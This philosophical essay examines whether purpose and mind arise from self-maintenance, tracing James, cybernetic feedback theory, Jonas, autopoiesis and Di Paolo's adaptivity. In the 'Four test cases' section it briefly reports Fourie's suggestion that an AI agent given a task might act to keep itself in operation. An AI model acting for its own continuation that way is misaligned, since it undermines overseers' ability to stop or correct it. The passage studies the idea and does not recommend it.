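# Self-maintenance, Purpose and Mind in Living Agents and Machines

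## The question and the concepts it needs

An animal looking for food seems to want something, while a falling stone or a running clock does not. Philosophers, biologists and psychologists disagree about what this difference consists in. Some argue that purposes, and perhaps minds, arise from self-maintenance, the activity by which a living thing contributes to the conditions it needs to continue existing. Others think that a suitable machine could have purposes without being alive.

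The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), illustrated the contrast with iron filings and a lover. The filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo's goal is fixed and his path can change without limit, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accident.

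James added a second, more exacting pair of examples. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water get trapped under an upturned jar, although a short dip back towards the rim would free them. A frog trapped there searches until it swims down, rounds the rim and reaches the air. The frog has to move away from the air to reach it. This matters because a detour alone is little evidence of a plan. A stream running downhill also gets round a boulder, but it settles in the first deep hollow it meets, even where a short climb would let it run on to the sea.

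James drew his criterion of mentality from these cases. It requires the pursuit of future ends and a choice of means for attaining them. Sticks and stones don't meet it because they never seem to move for the sake of anything, only when pushed, and then with no sign of choice. Usefulness alone is not enough. Digestion and the growth of plants benefit the organism, but James thought that automatic mechanism might well produce them.

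How can an end that does not yet exist affect what happens now? James thought the question idle for the filings, since their "end" is just where the forces behind them leave them. For intelligent agents, he answered that the *idea* of the end already exists and helps to determine what they do. This answer works well enough for Romeo, but it is less clear that a frog has ideas of ends, and biologists have worried about the point ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports four reasons that the biologist Ernst Mayr found for the continuing suspicion of purpose-talk in biology: it seems to bring in a special life-force, to let the future cause the present, to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and to attribute minds to things that have none. A good theory of purpose has to say what plays the role of James's idea in a creature or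 device that may have no ideas.

### The terms

Purposive behaviour is directed at an outcome and varies its means when obstacles or changed conditions require it. The frog's escape from the jar is an example. The definition does not include having a mind, so whether purposive behaviour requires one remains open.

Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of a belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary, which is about South Bend. The object need not exist. The name "Zeus" seems to be about someone, but there is no Zeus. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality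 and that nothing else does. Both parts of this claim can be disputed. A throbbing pain is surely mental, but many philosophers have doubted that it is about anything. Others reply that a pain has a felt location and so may be about that part of the body.

An intention, despite the similar spelling, is a narrower thing than intentionality. It is a state that commits an agent to bringing something about and guides the agent's action, as when someone intends to finish an article by the deadline. Intentions have intentionality, as Speaks points out, but so do beliefs and fears. A fear of flooding is about a flood, but it doesn't commit anyone to doing anything. A strong desire isn't an intention either, because a person can want something badly without having decided to pursue it.

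Philosophers of action disagree about whether intentions are mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally, and discusses what unites the three. Donald Davidson came to think that a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and most later work has followed him in treating such an intention as a state in its own right. Michael Thompson and others, following Elizabeth Anscombe, reply that someone who intends to do something is already in the process of doing it, even if only barely. The dispute matters for simple creatures because, if intending requires a state that can exist for weeks before any action, a frog hunting for air may behave purposively without having intentions.

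A function is what a part or a device is for, as opposed to the other things it does. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a beating sound, though only the pumping is its function. Similarly, noses hold up spectacles only by accident. Most theorists also want to allow for malfunction, so that a heart with a hole in it still has its function but performs it badly. The philosopher Robert Cummins disagrees. He takes a function to be a contribution to some capacity of the larger system, and on his view a heart too damaged to contribute lacks the function. A thing can have a function without behaving purposively, like a windscreen wiper that keeps sweeping after the rain has stopped.

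Intentionality, or aboutness, can be derived or original. The needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank only because people built the gauge and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A driver's belief that the tank is nearly empty seems to be about the tank whether or not anyone interprets it, and if so its intentionality is original. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* treats the sentences in a book like the gauge, since their meaning comes from the minds of author and reader. Gauges and maps are a problem for Brentano because they are about things but have no minds. His followers can respond with the weaker claim that only mental states have *original* intentionality.

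Those who make this retreat must explain how minds give words their meaning. On one well-developed account, a speaker means whatever she intends her audience to believe as a result of recognising that intention, and a community's words mean what its speakers use them to mean. Critics object that people also use words in private thought, with no audience. Philosophers also disagree about whether original intentionality itself has an explanation. Brentano is usually read as denying that it does. Most recent philosophers side with Jerry Fodor, whom Speaks quotes: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

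Purposes can be divided in a similar way. A system has an intrinsic purpose on its own account, and an extrinsic purpose only through its maker or user. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, illustrates the difference with Aristotle's examples of an oak and a bed. The oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces by its own nature. The bed is for sleeping on because people make and use it for that, and if it burns, it does so because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Having an intrinsic purpose does not entail having original intentionality, since one can consistently hold that an oak has purposes of its own but that none of its states is about anything.

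### Attribution, justification and truth

People discussing mind in animals and machines often confuse three questions: what leads people to attribute a mind to something, what justifies the attribution, and what makes it true. In medicine, for example, a rash may lead a parent to suspect measles, a blood test may justify the diagnosis, and the infection makes it true. A child can have the rash, or even a positive test, without having measles.

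James moved between the questions within a single chapter. "We all use this test" is a claim about how people sort things. When he added that only actions done for an end, with a choice of means, are indubitable expressions of mind, he made a claim about evidence. He did not say that having a mind *consists in* such actions, and he adopted the criterion mainly to mark out the subject of his book. So if something passed his test without having a mind, that would show that the evidence is fallible, but it would not settle what a mind is.

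The separation also limits what experiments can settle. If infants treat a moving disc as an agent, psychologists learn what triggers the attribution, but not whether the disc is an agent. An account of what purposes are, such as the self-maintenance proposal, has to explain when attributions of purpose are true. It can be correct even if nobody thinks about self-maintenance when deciding that a dog wants its dinner.

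### Intention and consciousness

Consciousness here means felt experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. At a given moment, a person can have experiences without intentions, or intentions without experiences. Someone dozing in a warm bath may feel warmth without intending anything, and someone who has decided to resign on Friday still intends to do so during dreamless sleep on Thursday night. It may still be true that only beings capable of experience can have intentions, but that claim needs an argument, and evidence that a system plans is not by itself evidence that it feels.

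James saw that his criterion would not settle questions about consciousness. In the second chapter of *The Principles of Psychology*, he described a man hurrying to catch a train. A cinder gets into the man's eye, and his eyelids close and tears wash it out. When he stumbles, his hands shoot forward to break the fall. Both reactions are automatic, but he runs for the carriage with a conscious purpose. An outside observer, who cannot perceive the man's consciousness, might be unable to tell the automatic acts from the voluntary one, since all suit their ends. James reported that writers had drawn opposite conclusions. Some supposed that even the lowest reflexes involve a feeling of which we are unaware. Others held that even voluntary actions suit their ends because of physiology alone, whether or not consciousness accompanies them.

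The experimental evidence in this dispute came from mutilated frogs. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it away with its right foot. If that foot is cut off, the stump moves uselessly, and then, after a pause, many frogs use the left foot instead. Two nineteenth-century writers, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that no mere machine would behave this way, because the right trigger of a shotgun does not try to fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James thought the frog seemed to be deliberating during the pause, but he also compared the regularity of its movements to that of a jumping-jack on a string.

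He declined to judge whether Pflüger and Lewes had reasoned well. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that the frog differs from a simple mechanism such as a shotgun. A more elaborate mechanism could have a second response ready in case the first fails, and the frog's spinal cord may be such a mechanism. The experiment does establish that an animal without a brain can reach the same result with a different limb. Treating this as proof of feeling requires a further premise about consciousness, which the experiment does not supply.

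### Aristotle, Descartes and Kant

The idea that life and purpose belong together is very old. Aristotle held that natural things contain their own source of motion and rest, which artefacts as such lack, and that nutrition is present in everything alive, as Fourie recounts. He placed the goals of living things in the organism itself, whereas Plato had placed them in eternal Forms that a divine craftsman copied. In the seventeenth century Descartes treated animals as machines, whose movements follow from the arrangement of their parts as a clock's do. One can call a clock a mechanism, meaning an inanimate device whose parts and the forces on them explain its motions, without agreeing with him about animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes and Hobbes saw William Harvey's work on the circulation of the blood as a turn away from explanation by ends, while Robert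 Boyle thought it suited both mechanical explanation and explanation by ends. Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), described an organism as a natural purpose, a thing that is both cause and effect of itself, because its parts produce and maintain one another. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it, whereas a tree's leaves feed the trunk that grows them. Yet Kant also thought this purposiveness was only apparent, a result of the limits of human understanding. Most modern defenders of self-maintenance accept his account of how an organism's parts depend on one another but reject his view that its purposiveness is only apparent.

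### Four test cases

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is alive and has no nervous system. *Escherichia coli* swims in short runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a new direction more or less at random. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration rises along a run, so on the whole it drifts towards the food that keeps it alive. It gets there by varying its path, as Romeo does, but it doesn't choose each new direction.

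A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. It can hold that temperature even with a window open, if the boiler is powerful enough. But its owner chose the temperature, and the thermostat won't be damaged if the room drops slightly below freezing.

A candle flame poses the opposite problem. Its heat melts the wax and vaporises what the wick draws up, which feeds the flame, and the rising hot gas pulls in fresh air. The flame therefore helps maintain the conditions for its own burning, but hardly anyone thinks it is trying to stay alight.

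The last case is a language-model agent, a neural network trained to continue text that software runs in a loop with memory and tools. Asked to repair a faulty program, such an agent can run the tests, read the error messages and try a different repair if the first one fails. Judged by behaviour alone, it pursues a fixed end by varying means, as James described. Fourie nevertheless classes AI systems with the bed, because people impose the systems' ends through design, training and deployment. He adds that an imposed end, pursued for long enough, can make further conditions necessary for achieving it, and self-preservation is among the goals he discusses. An artificial system might then act to stay in operation in order to complete a task somebody gave it. The bacterium's survival serves no one else's task, and how much this difference matters is disputed.

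Four accounts of purpose give different verdicts on these cases:

- A system has a purpose when it uses feedback, correcting its behaviour by the gap that remains between its present state and a goal, whatever it is made of.
- Only a system that keeps itself in existence, as a living cell does by producing its own parts (autopoiesis), has purposes on its own account, because only such a system has something to lose.
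- What a trait or an internal state is for depends on its history, that is, on the effects for which natural selection, or some similar process such as training, favoured it.
- To have purposes is to behave in ways that an observer predicts best by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance.

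## Purpose as feedback, in animals and machines alike

The feedback account of purpose came out of wartime engineering. In the early 1940s the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the activity of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one, such as the gap between a bursting shell and its target. Wiener and Bigelow developed this idea with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a seven-page article that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

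### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed studying objects only from the outside. They considered what goes into an object (any outside event that modifies it) and what comes out (any change it makes in its surroundings), and left its internal structure to a separate inquiry. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Since that covers nearly everything, they used a series of questions to divide behaviour into kinds.

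They first classified behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, even if it stored that energy long before. A stone in flight behaves passively because all its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it controls energy that stays in the air around it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise purposeless or random. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought that voluntary action gives the idea of purpose a firm basis. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose of bringing it to her mouth, and doesn't command certain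 muscles to contract by certain amounts in a certain order. They took this to be a fact of physiology, not an arbitrary interpretation.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the earlier claim that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no goal. They build a clock for a purpose, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but it can also be fired at random. The paper classes a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as "intrinsically" purposeful because, unlike with the gun, reaching a target is part of how it works. This doesn't imply that the torpedo has a purpose of its own, as Aristotle thought an oak does.

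Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Engineers call it positive feedback when an amplifier returns some of its output to its input and so boosts the signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does and holds back any output that would overshoot. A snake striking at a frog does not use negative feedback, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Similarly, a machine that cannot sense light can hit a lamp if somebody has aimed it at the lamp. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because it also suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, reconciles the two statements by supposing that a signal from the frog sets off the strike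 but no further signal corrects it.

Finally, behaviour that uses feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, but there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat makes a first-order prediction when it runs towards where a mouse is going to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone requires the thrower to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow is more complicated still. Prediction is also limited by the senses. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can judge only distance by smell. The three conjectured that people differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage.

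They reserved the old word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback. They thought teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people defined it as implying a cause that comes after its effect. A torpedo's rudder responds at each moment to the error at that moment, so its steering involves no such cause. But they also declared purposefulness "quite independent of causality", which Nahas finds very odd. He thinks they most likely meant that we refer to purposes when we describe a system from outside, and to causes when we describe how it works.

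### A loop at work, and a wall in its way

Consider a device that runs along a straight track towards a goal. Its position is x and the goal's position is g, both in metres. It measures the difference and sets its speed accordingly:

dx/dt = −k(x − g)

The constant k sets how strongly the device responds to an error. Suppose k is 0.5 per second and the device starts 10 metres short. It sets off at 5 metres per second and slows as the gap closes, and the distance remaining after t seconds is 10 × e^(−0.5t). After 2 seconds it is about 3.7 metres short, after 4 seconds about 1.4 metres, and after 10 seconds about 7 centimetres. If someone shoves it backwards, it measures the new error and sets off again, so no one has to foresee the shove.

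Prediction helps when the goal is moving. If the goal recedes at 1 metre per second, the device ends up trailing it by 2 metres, because it travels that fast only when its error is 2 metres. An amoeba following a moving source would also lag behind. If the device instead steers for where the goal will be 2 seconds later, as the cat does with the mouse, the lag disappears.

Feedback can also go wrong when the error readings reach the motor late. The device overshoots, turns back and overshoots again. With this value of k, the swings grow if the delay is more than about 3.1 seconds. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that misses its target because of such swings, and compared it with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings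 more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth's group suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

Suppose the device is on an open floor, with a wall across its path 6 metres short of the goal and extending 8 metres to either side. The device hits the wall after about a second. The equation still gives a speed of 3 metres per second, straight ahead, so the wheels spin and the error stays at 6 metres. A larger k would only make the device push harder. It is as stuck as James's iron filings behind their card. The ends of the wall are 10 metres from the goal, so to reach one the device would have to increase its error from 6 metres to 10, which the rule never makes it do.

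To go round the wall, the device needs a way to detect that it is stuck, for instance by checking whether the error falls while the motor runs. It then needs another action to try, such as following the wall at a fixed distance. It also has to store the goal while it moves away from it, and it needs a rule for when to turn back, such as when nothing stands between it and the goal. This would be enough for a straight wall, but in a maze the device would also need a record of where it had been. A cruder method is to set off occasionally in a random direction, as a bacterium does when it tumbles, and get round the wall by luck.

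Following a wall at a fixed distance is also a feedback loop, with a different goal, so a defender of the feedback account can rightly say that getting round the wall takes only more feedback. But the arrangement of the loops now matters, because the device has to keep one goal while it pursues another that temporarily takes it the wrong way. The 1943 classification doesn't capture this difference. It ranks behaviour by prediction, and a device could be excellent at intercepting moving targets and still push at the wall for ever. The classification's definition of teleological behaviour covers both the stuck device and the one that gets round, so it is weaker than James's criterion, which required a choice of means.

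### What the account has in its favour

On this account, an experimenter can test whether something has a purpose without deciding whether it has a mind or what it is made of. If a ship changes course and the torpedo turns after it, the torpedo was steering for the ship. A clock fails a similar test, because if someone turns its hands back an hour, it stays an hour slow without catching up.

Treating purpose as feedback also removes most of what made biologists nervous about purposes, since a thermostat works by feedback and has no special life-force. The social scientist Lawrence Frank, introducing a collection of papers on "teleological mechanisms" in 1948, insisted that the new concepts carry "no psychic or vitalistic assumptions". *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022), a study of this episode, quotes him alongside Wiener, who thought cybernetics had shown that the quarrel between mechanists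 and vitalists was badly posed. If a mechanism can be purposeful, biologists can explain an animal's movements by their causes and also say what the movements are for.

A shared vocabulary for animals and machines was also useful. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that the two differ greatly inside, organisms being mostly colloids and proteins and machines mostly metal, but found that their broad classes of behaviour were the same. Physiologists were ready for this idea because Walter Cannon, with whom Rosenblueth had worked, had shown how living bodies hold many crucial variables constant. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* describes how physiologists and engineers found a common subject in signals travelling in closed paths, where the information mattered and the energy did not. The suggestion about the cerebellum is the best evidence that the shared vocabulary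 was more than a metaphor, because it used engineers' knowledge of unstable machines to make a claim about the brain that neurologists could check. In the preface to a later edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener could treat the role of feedback in biology as well established.

The account defines purposeful behaviour and does not imply that a torpedo has beliefs or feels anything. The obvious fact that torpedoes have no experiences is therefore not an objection to it. A critic has to show that the definition classifies the wrong behaviour as purposeful, or that it leaves out something that is part of purpose itself.

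### Taylor's attack and the reply

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried the main dispute, with a critique by the American philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder from Taylor. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) criticised the 1943 paper's definitions. He observed that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a perfectly static object "behaves" whenever things move around it. The 1943 paper also doesn't define "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. If that is enough for a goal, almost anything would seem to have one.

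Rosenblueth and Wiener replied wearily in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed Taylor's complaints, including one about the idea that a system may reach a final condition, and remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They also rebuked him for not saying what he took purpose to be. As Nahas points out, they also changed their classification to allow passive behaviour to be purposeful, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel.

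This change makes the problem of breadth worse. A compass needle swings back to the north when someone flicks it, but a marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom. A hot cup of tea is even more awkward. Nobody thinks it is trying to reach room temperature, but it cools at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's, so it obeys the equation given for the device on the track, with temperature in place of position.

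The tea example can be answered, but only by looking at how the systems work inside. In a thermostat, a weak signal about the room's temperature switches a separate and far more powerful supply of heat. If the signal wire is cut, the boiler still works but the regulation stops. The tea has no such wire, because the difference in temperature itself drives the flow of heat. So feedback control does differ from mere settling down, but Rosenblueth and colleagues had set aside the internal workings that distinguish them when they chose to look only at inputs and outputs.

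Taylor accepted the criticism and offered his own account in the rejoinder, modelled on Ducasse's in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926). It explains purposive behaviour by a desire and a belief, either of which may be tacit. Taylor said that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. This account excludes tea and torpedoes from purposive behaviour. But it can't explain the purposes of simple creatures unless we say that a bacterium has tacit beliefs about sugar. And because it starts from beliefs and desires, it can't help explain them in terms of something simpler.

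### Looking for what is not there

Suppose a woman searches every drawer in the house for a passport that her husband threw away last month and that has since been incinerated. Her search is clearly purposeful. Yet the 1943 definition requires a final condition in which she is correlated with another object, and that object no longer exists, so no signals from the goal can guide her either. Critics call this the problem of the missing goal object. Taylor raised it, and another American philosopher, Israel Scheffler, pressed it again in 1959.

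A person's outward behaviour on other occasions can show what she is looking for now. If she finds her passport and stops looking whenever it is in the drawer, that pattern shows that she is after the passport today, even if it isn't there. There is no such pattern for the explorers who looked for a fountain of youth, because no search of that kind has ever succeeded. Perhaps they would have stopped if they had found one, but what would have counted as finding one depends on their idea of the fountain, and that idea, rather than any actual fountain, kept them searching.

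The better reply puts the goal inside the system. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, an essay that links the respectable part of the old "final cause" to the feedback loop, observes that people looking for misplaced car keys know what they want, and that past experience guides them, not a future event. The equation allows this, because g can simply be a number in the device's memory. A robot that stores its charger's location will drive there even if somebody has taken the charger away.

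I think this reply succeeds as far as guidance is concerned, but it has a price.

An observer can no longer tell the robot's goal from its relation to the things around it, and has to work out what it has stored. Moving the charger can help show this. If the robot follows the charger, it was steering for the charger, and if it goes to the old spot, it was steering for a place. A more serious problem is that the stored number now stands for something that may not exist, so it seems to have intentionality, which the theory of feedback doesn't explain. The loop alone doesn't determine whether g is about a place, a charger or a supply of electricity. *The Things We Do* finds the same gap in the early literature, which left open how a system represents its purpose and where the purpose comes from. It adds that the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* lists "purpose" only in "purpose tremor", the shaking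 of the hand with the glass.

Perry had already seen the need for something inside the agent. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), he provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. An expectation can exist when its object does not, so the definition covers the case of the woman with the missing passport. Taylor cited the article instead for its review of a thesis almost identical to the feedback account, including thermostats and steam-engine governors, more than thirty years before the debate in *Philosophy of Science*. Wiener may well have met such ideas early, since according to Nahas he knew Perry from his time as a graduate student at Harvard.

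### Serving a purpose and having one

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made a more radical objection in 1953. He thought cybernetics confused serving a purpose with having one. He rejected the broader claim that the same concepts apply, in the same sense, to guided missiles, animals and human thought, though he did not dispute the engineering.

Sachs reconstructs the argument from Jonas's example of a torpedo. If a human pilot steers the torpedo, the purpose of hitting the ship is plainly the pilot's, and the torpedo is her instrument. Suppose a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder then replaces the pilot. The regulator is another mechanical part that, like the rest, can't hold off its own decay, so it has no purpose of its own. Jonas thought it would be strange if the purpose had now moved to the torpedo as a whole. The torpedo still serves the purpose of the people who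 built and launched it. Animals, by contrast, act because of what they need or care about, and feedback includes no notion of need. Jonas traced need to a living body's dependence on constant exchange with its surroundings.

A defender of feedback may answer that Jonas's argument changes the subject. Rosenblueth and colleagues asked what makes behaviour goal-directed, not who benefits from it, and the torpedo goes on chasing the ship even if everyone who launched it has died. The reply is partly right, because Jonas's argument doesn't refute their classification as a classification of behaviour. But the reply leaves open whose purpose the behaviour serves. Nahas argues that extrinsic purposes presuppose somebody who has intrinsic ones, so not all purposes can be extrinsic. If he is right, feedback could at most explain how a system pursues a purpose, not why the purpose is the system's own.

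The fact that the torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds, and so can't benefit from success, supports Jonas less than it seems to. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his friends, but no one concludes that the soldier's purpose belonged to somebody else. On Jonas's view, the torpedo is different because nothing was ever at stake for it, whether it hit or missed.

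Sachs thinks that Jonas was right about cybernetics, but for a reason Jonas would not have accepted. Jonas believed that no account based on circular causes could capture the purposes of living things. Sachs replies that cybernetics chose the wrong kind of circular causation. A torpedo's signals circulate through a guidance system that was made in a factory and that they do nothing to maintain, whereas an organism's activity helps to produce the structures that make the activity possible. Sachs calls this second circularity "not informational but constitutional". He finds it in recent theoretical biology, in the idea of closure of constraints, which holds that the structures that channel an organism's processes depend on one another for their upkeep. If that idea works, there is a scientific way to tell an organism from a torpedo.

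Sachs disagrees with Jonas more sharply over phenomenology, the study of experience as one lives through it. Jonas argued that a perfect mathematician who knew all of physics and nothing else would see particles gathering and dispersing but would never notice that some of them formed a living individual. We do notice, he thought, because we are living bodies ourselves and know from within what that is like. "Life can only be known by life," he wrote. The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward have objected that Jonas projects human self-knowledge onto everything alive. Sachs agrees that a scientific research programme shouldn't rest on Jonas's argument, but he leaves open whether it has a place in a broader philosophy of nature, which tries to make sense of what the sciences have found.

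Sachs has the stronger argument. We may well see hunger in a dog because we have felt it ourselves, but it doesn't follow that experience is what makes it true that the dog is hungry, or that no other evidence could establish it. His replacement may not do everything Jonas wanted, though. Sachs grants in his notes that it isn't entirely obvious why additional constraints should distinguish an organism from a merely self-organising system, such as a flame. He also grants that the biologists may have specified the kind of circle that underlies purposes without explaining how purposes arise from processes that have none. Jonas could ask, too, whether a system that keeps rebuilding itself thereby *needs* anything, or only lasts longer than one that doesn't.

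## Purpose as the activity of keeping oneself alive

Jonas's complaint that a torpedo has nothing at stake rests on a theory of what an organism has at stake, which he set out most fully in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone keeps the same matter and goes on existing without doing anything, as long as nothing destroys it. An animal has to keep itself in existence by continually replacing its matter. It takes in food and oxygen, builds part of them into its body and gets rid of the rest, and if it stops for long enough it dies.

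Jonas had begun to work this out as a soldier in 1944. *A Greater Freedom* (2013), a study of his thought, recounts that his wife sent him recent publications in biology and he replied with "teaching-letters". In the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944* he described life as an organising form "which has itself for a goal". The form can last while its matter comes and goes. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo explains that for Jonas this gives an organism a double relation to matter that a stone does not have. The organism is free of any particular matter, because other atoms of the same kind will do, but it always needs some.

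In a short appendix, Jonas made two exceptions to his general view, claiming that DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals stay outside metabolism. Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, reject both exceptions and think the general view is better without them. The biological evidence supports rejecting them. Cells keep cutting out damaged stretches of DNA and filling the gaps with new material, and a nerve cell that lasts a lifetime replaces most of its proteins many times.

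According to *Life at the Margins of Matter* (2026), one of Jonas's central aims was to restore the distinction between organic and inorganic matter. Exchange of matter alone can't establish this distinction, because a waterfall also keeps its shape while the water in it changes, and a candle flame takes in wax and air and gives off soot and gas.

### Self-production without purpose

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela offered a more exact description in the early 1970s. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components interact to keep regenerating the network, and they also form it into a distinct unit in space. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together for the reactions to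 continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because the cars it makes don't go on to make the factory. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) claimed that autopoiesis is both necessary and sufficient for life, so anyone who built a physical system with this organisation would have made a living thing.

Maturana and Varela, who introduced the idea of autopoiesis, denied that organisms have purposes, which is surprising given how later writers used the idea. "Living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are purposeless systems," they wrote. On their view, a machine's organisation consists of relations between its components and rules by which these change, and each state follows from the one before. Someone who says that a chick grows wings in order to fly is thinking of both the early state and the late one, and adds the purpose that connects them. Maturana and Varela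 knew that some organisms, including humans, appear to set aims in advance, but they replied that aims belong to the way we talk about our actions.

Maturana had illustrated a related point with two teams of thirteen builders. The first team has a leader with plans and drawings of a finished house. Each member of the second has a copy of the same book, which never mentions a house and contains only directions for what to do in a given position next to given neighbours. Both teams build a house, but only the first is trying to. Maturana thought that genes and nervous systems work like the second team's books. In another example, a pilot lands in complete darkness by his instruments and is bewildered when his friends congratulate him on the landing, because all he did was keep the readings within certain limits.

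These examples prove less than he wanted. They show that a process can reliably lead to a result that nobody is aiming for. But the builders in the second team are trying to follow their directions, and the pilot is trying to control his readings. The pilot's friends were wrong about *which* purpose he had. If a cell is like the pilot, observers may have misidentified its goal, but showing that it has no goal takes a further argument.

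Varela eventually changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, published in 2002, the year after his death, he and Andreas Weber returned to Kant's idea of a natural purpose and drew on Jonas to argue that the purposes of organisms are real. They thought that an organism, by producing itself, creates a point of view from which its surroundings are good or bad for its continued existence. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it, such as a bacterium. Maturana did not adopt this view. *Living systems* compares the two positions on whether anything about living beings requires a language of purpose that scientists avoid elsewhere.

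Varela's side of this split became part of the enactive approach, which explains mind as the activity by which a living body maintains itself and makes sense of its surroundings. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive approach*, acknowledge that its key ideas extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it. On the question of purpose, the approach clearly departs from it. No discovery about cells prompted this reversal, so the concept of self-production itself has to justify it. In the original framework, value only ruled things out, and whatever didn't destroy the organism was allowed. Barrett, who has examined the enactive idea of value, finds it unclear whether Weber and Varela meant to go beyond that in their 2002 paper.

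### Better and worse

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) tried to go beyond Maturana and Varela's concept of self-production, which is all or nothing. A cell with one minute to live is producing itself just as fully as one surrounded by sugar. Self-production therefore provides a single norm, which the cell meets fully until it stops producing itself, so by that norm things cannot go better or worse for the cell while it is alive.

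Di Paolo's remedy was to require what he called adaptivity. A system is viable as long as it stays within the range of conditions in which it continues to exist. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, tell whether a change is carrying it towards the edge of that range or away from it, and it acts to turn dangerous changes into safe ones.

Imagine two cells that each have 20 units of stored energy and die when the store reaches zero. Each burns 1 unit a minute and takes in 0.6 from its poor surroundings, so the store shrinks by 0.4 a minute and will last 50 minutes. One cell never changes its behavior. After 40 minutes, with 4 units left, it is in far more danger than it was after 10 minutes, with 16, but nothing in the cell responds to the difference. The other cell has a chemical switch that makes it swim when its store falls to 10 units, which happens after 25 minutes.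 Swimming burns an extra 0.1 units a minute, so the remaining energy will last 20 minutes instead of 25. The cell recovers if it reaches sugar in time, but otherwise it dies 5 minutes sooner than the first cell.

The swimming cell's own workings distinguish worse from better, and its response can succeed or fail. The cell doesn't have to feel hungry for this to be true. The chemical switch is also a feedback device, much like a thermostat set to 10, so Di Paolo's account keeps the feedback account and adds that the loop controls something the loop's own existence depends on.

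### Three conditions for an agent

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) made adaptivity one part of a full definition of agency. They objected that earlier definitions explained agents in terms of perception, action and goals, which need explaining just as much. They started from a description they hoped nobody would dispute, that an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derived three conditions: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

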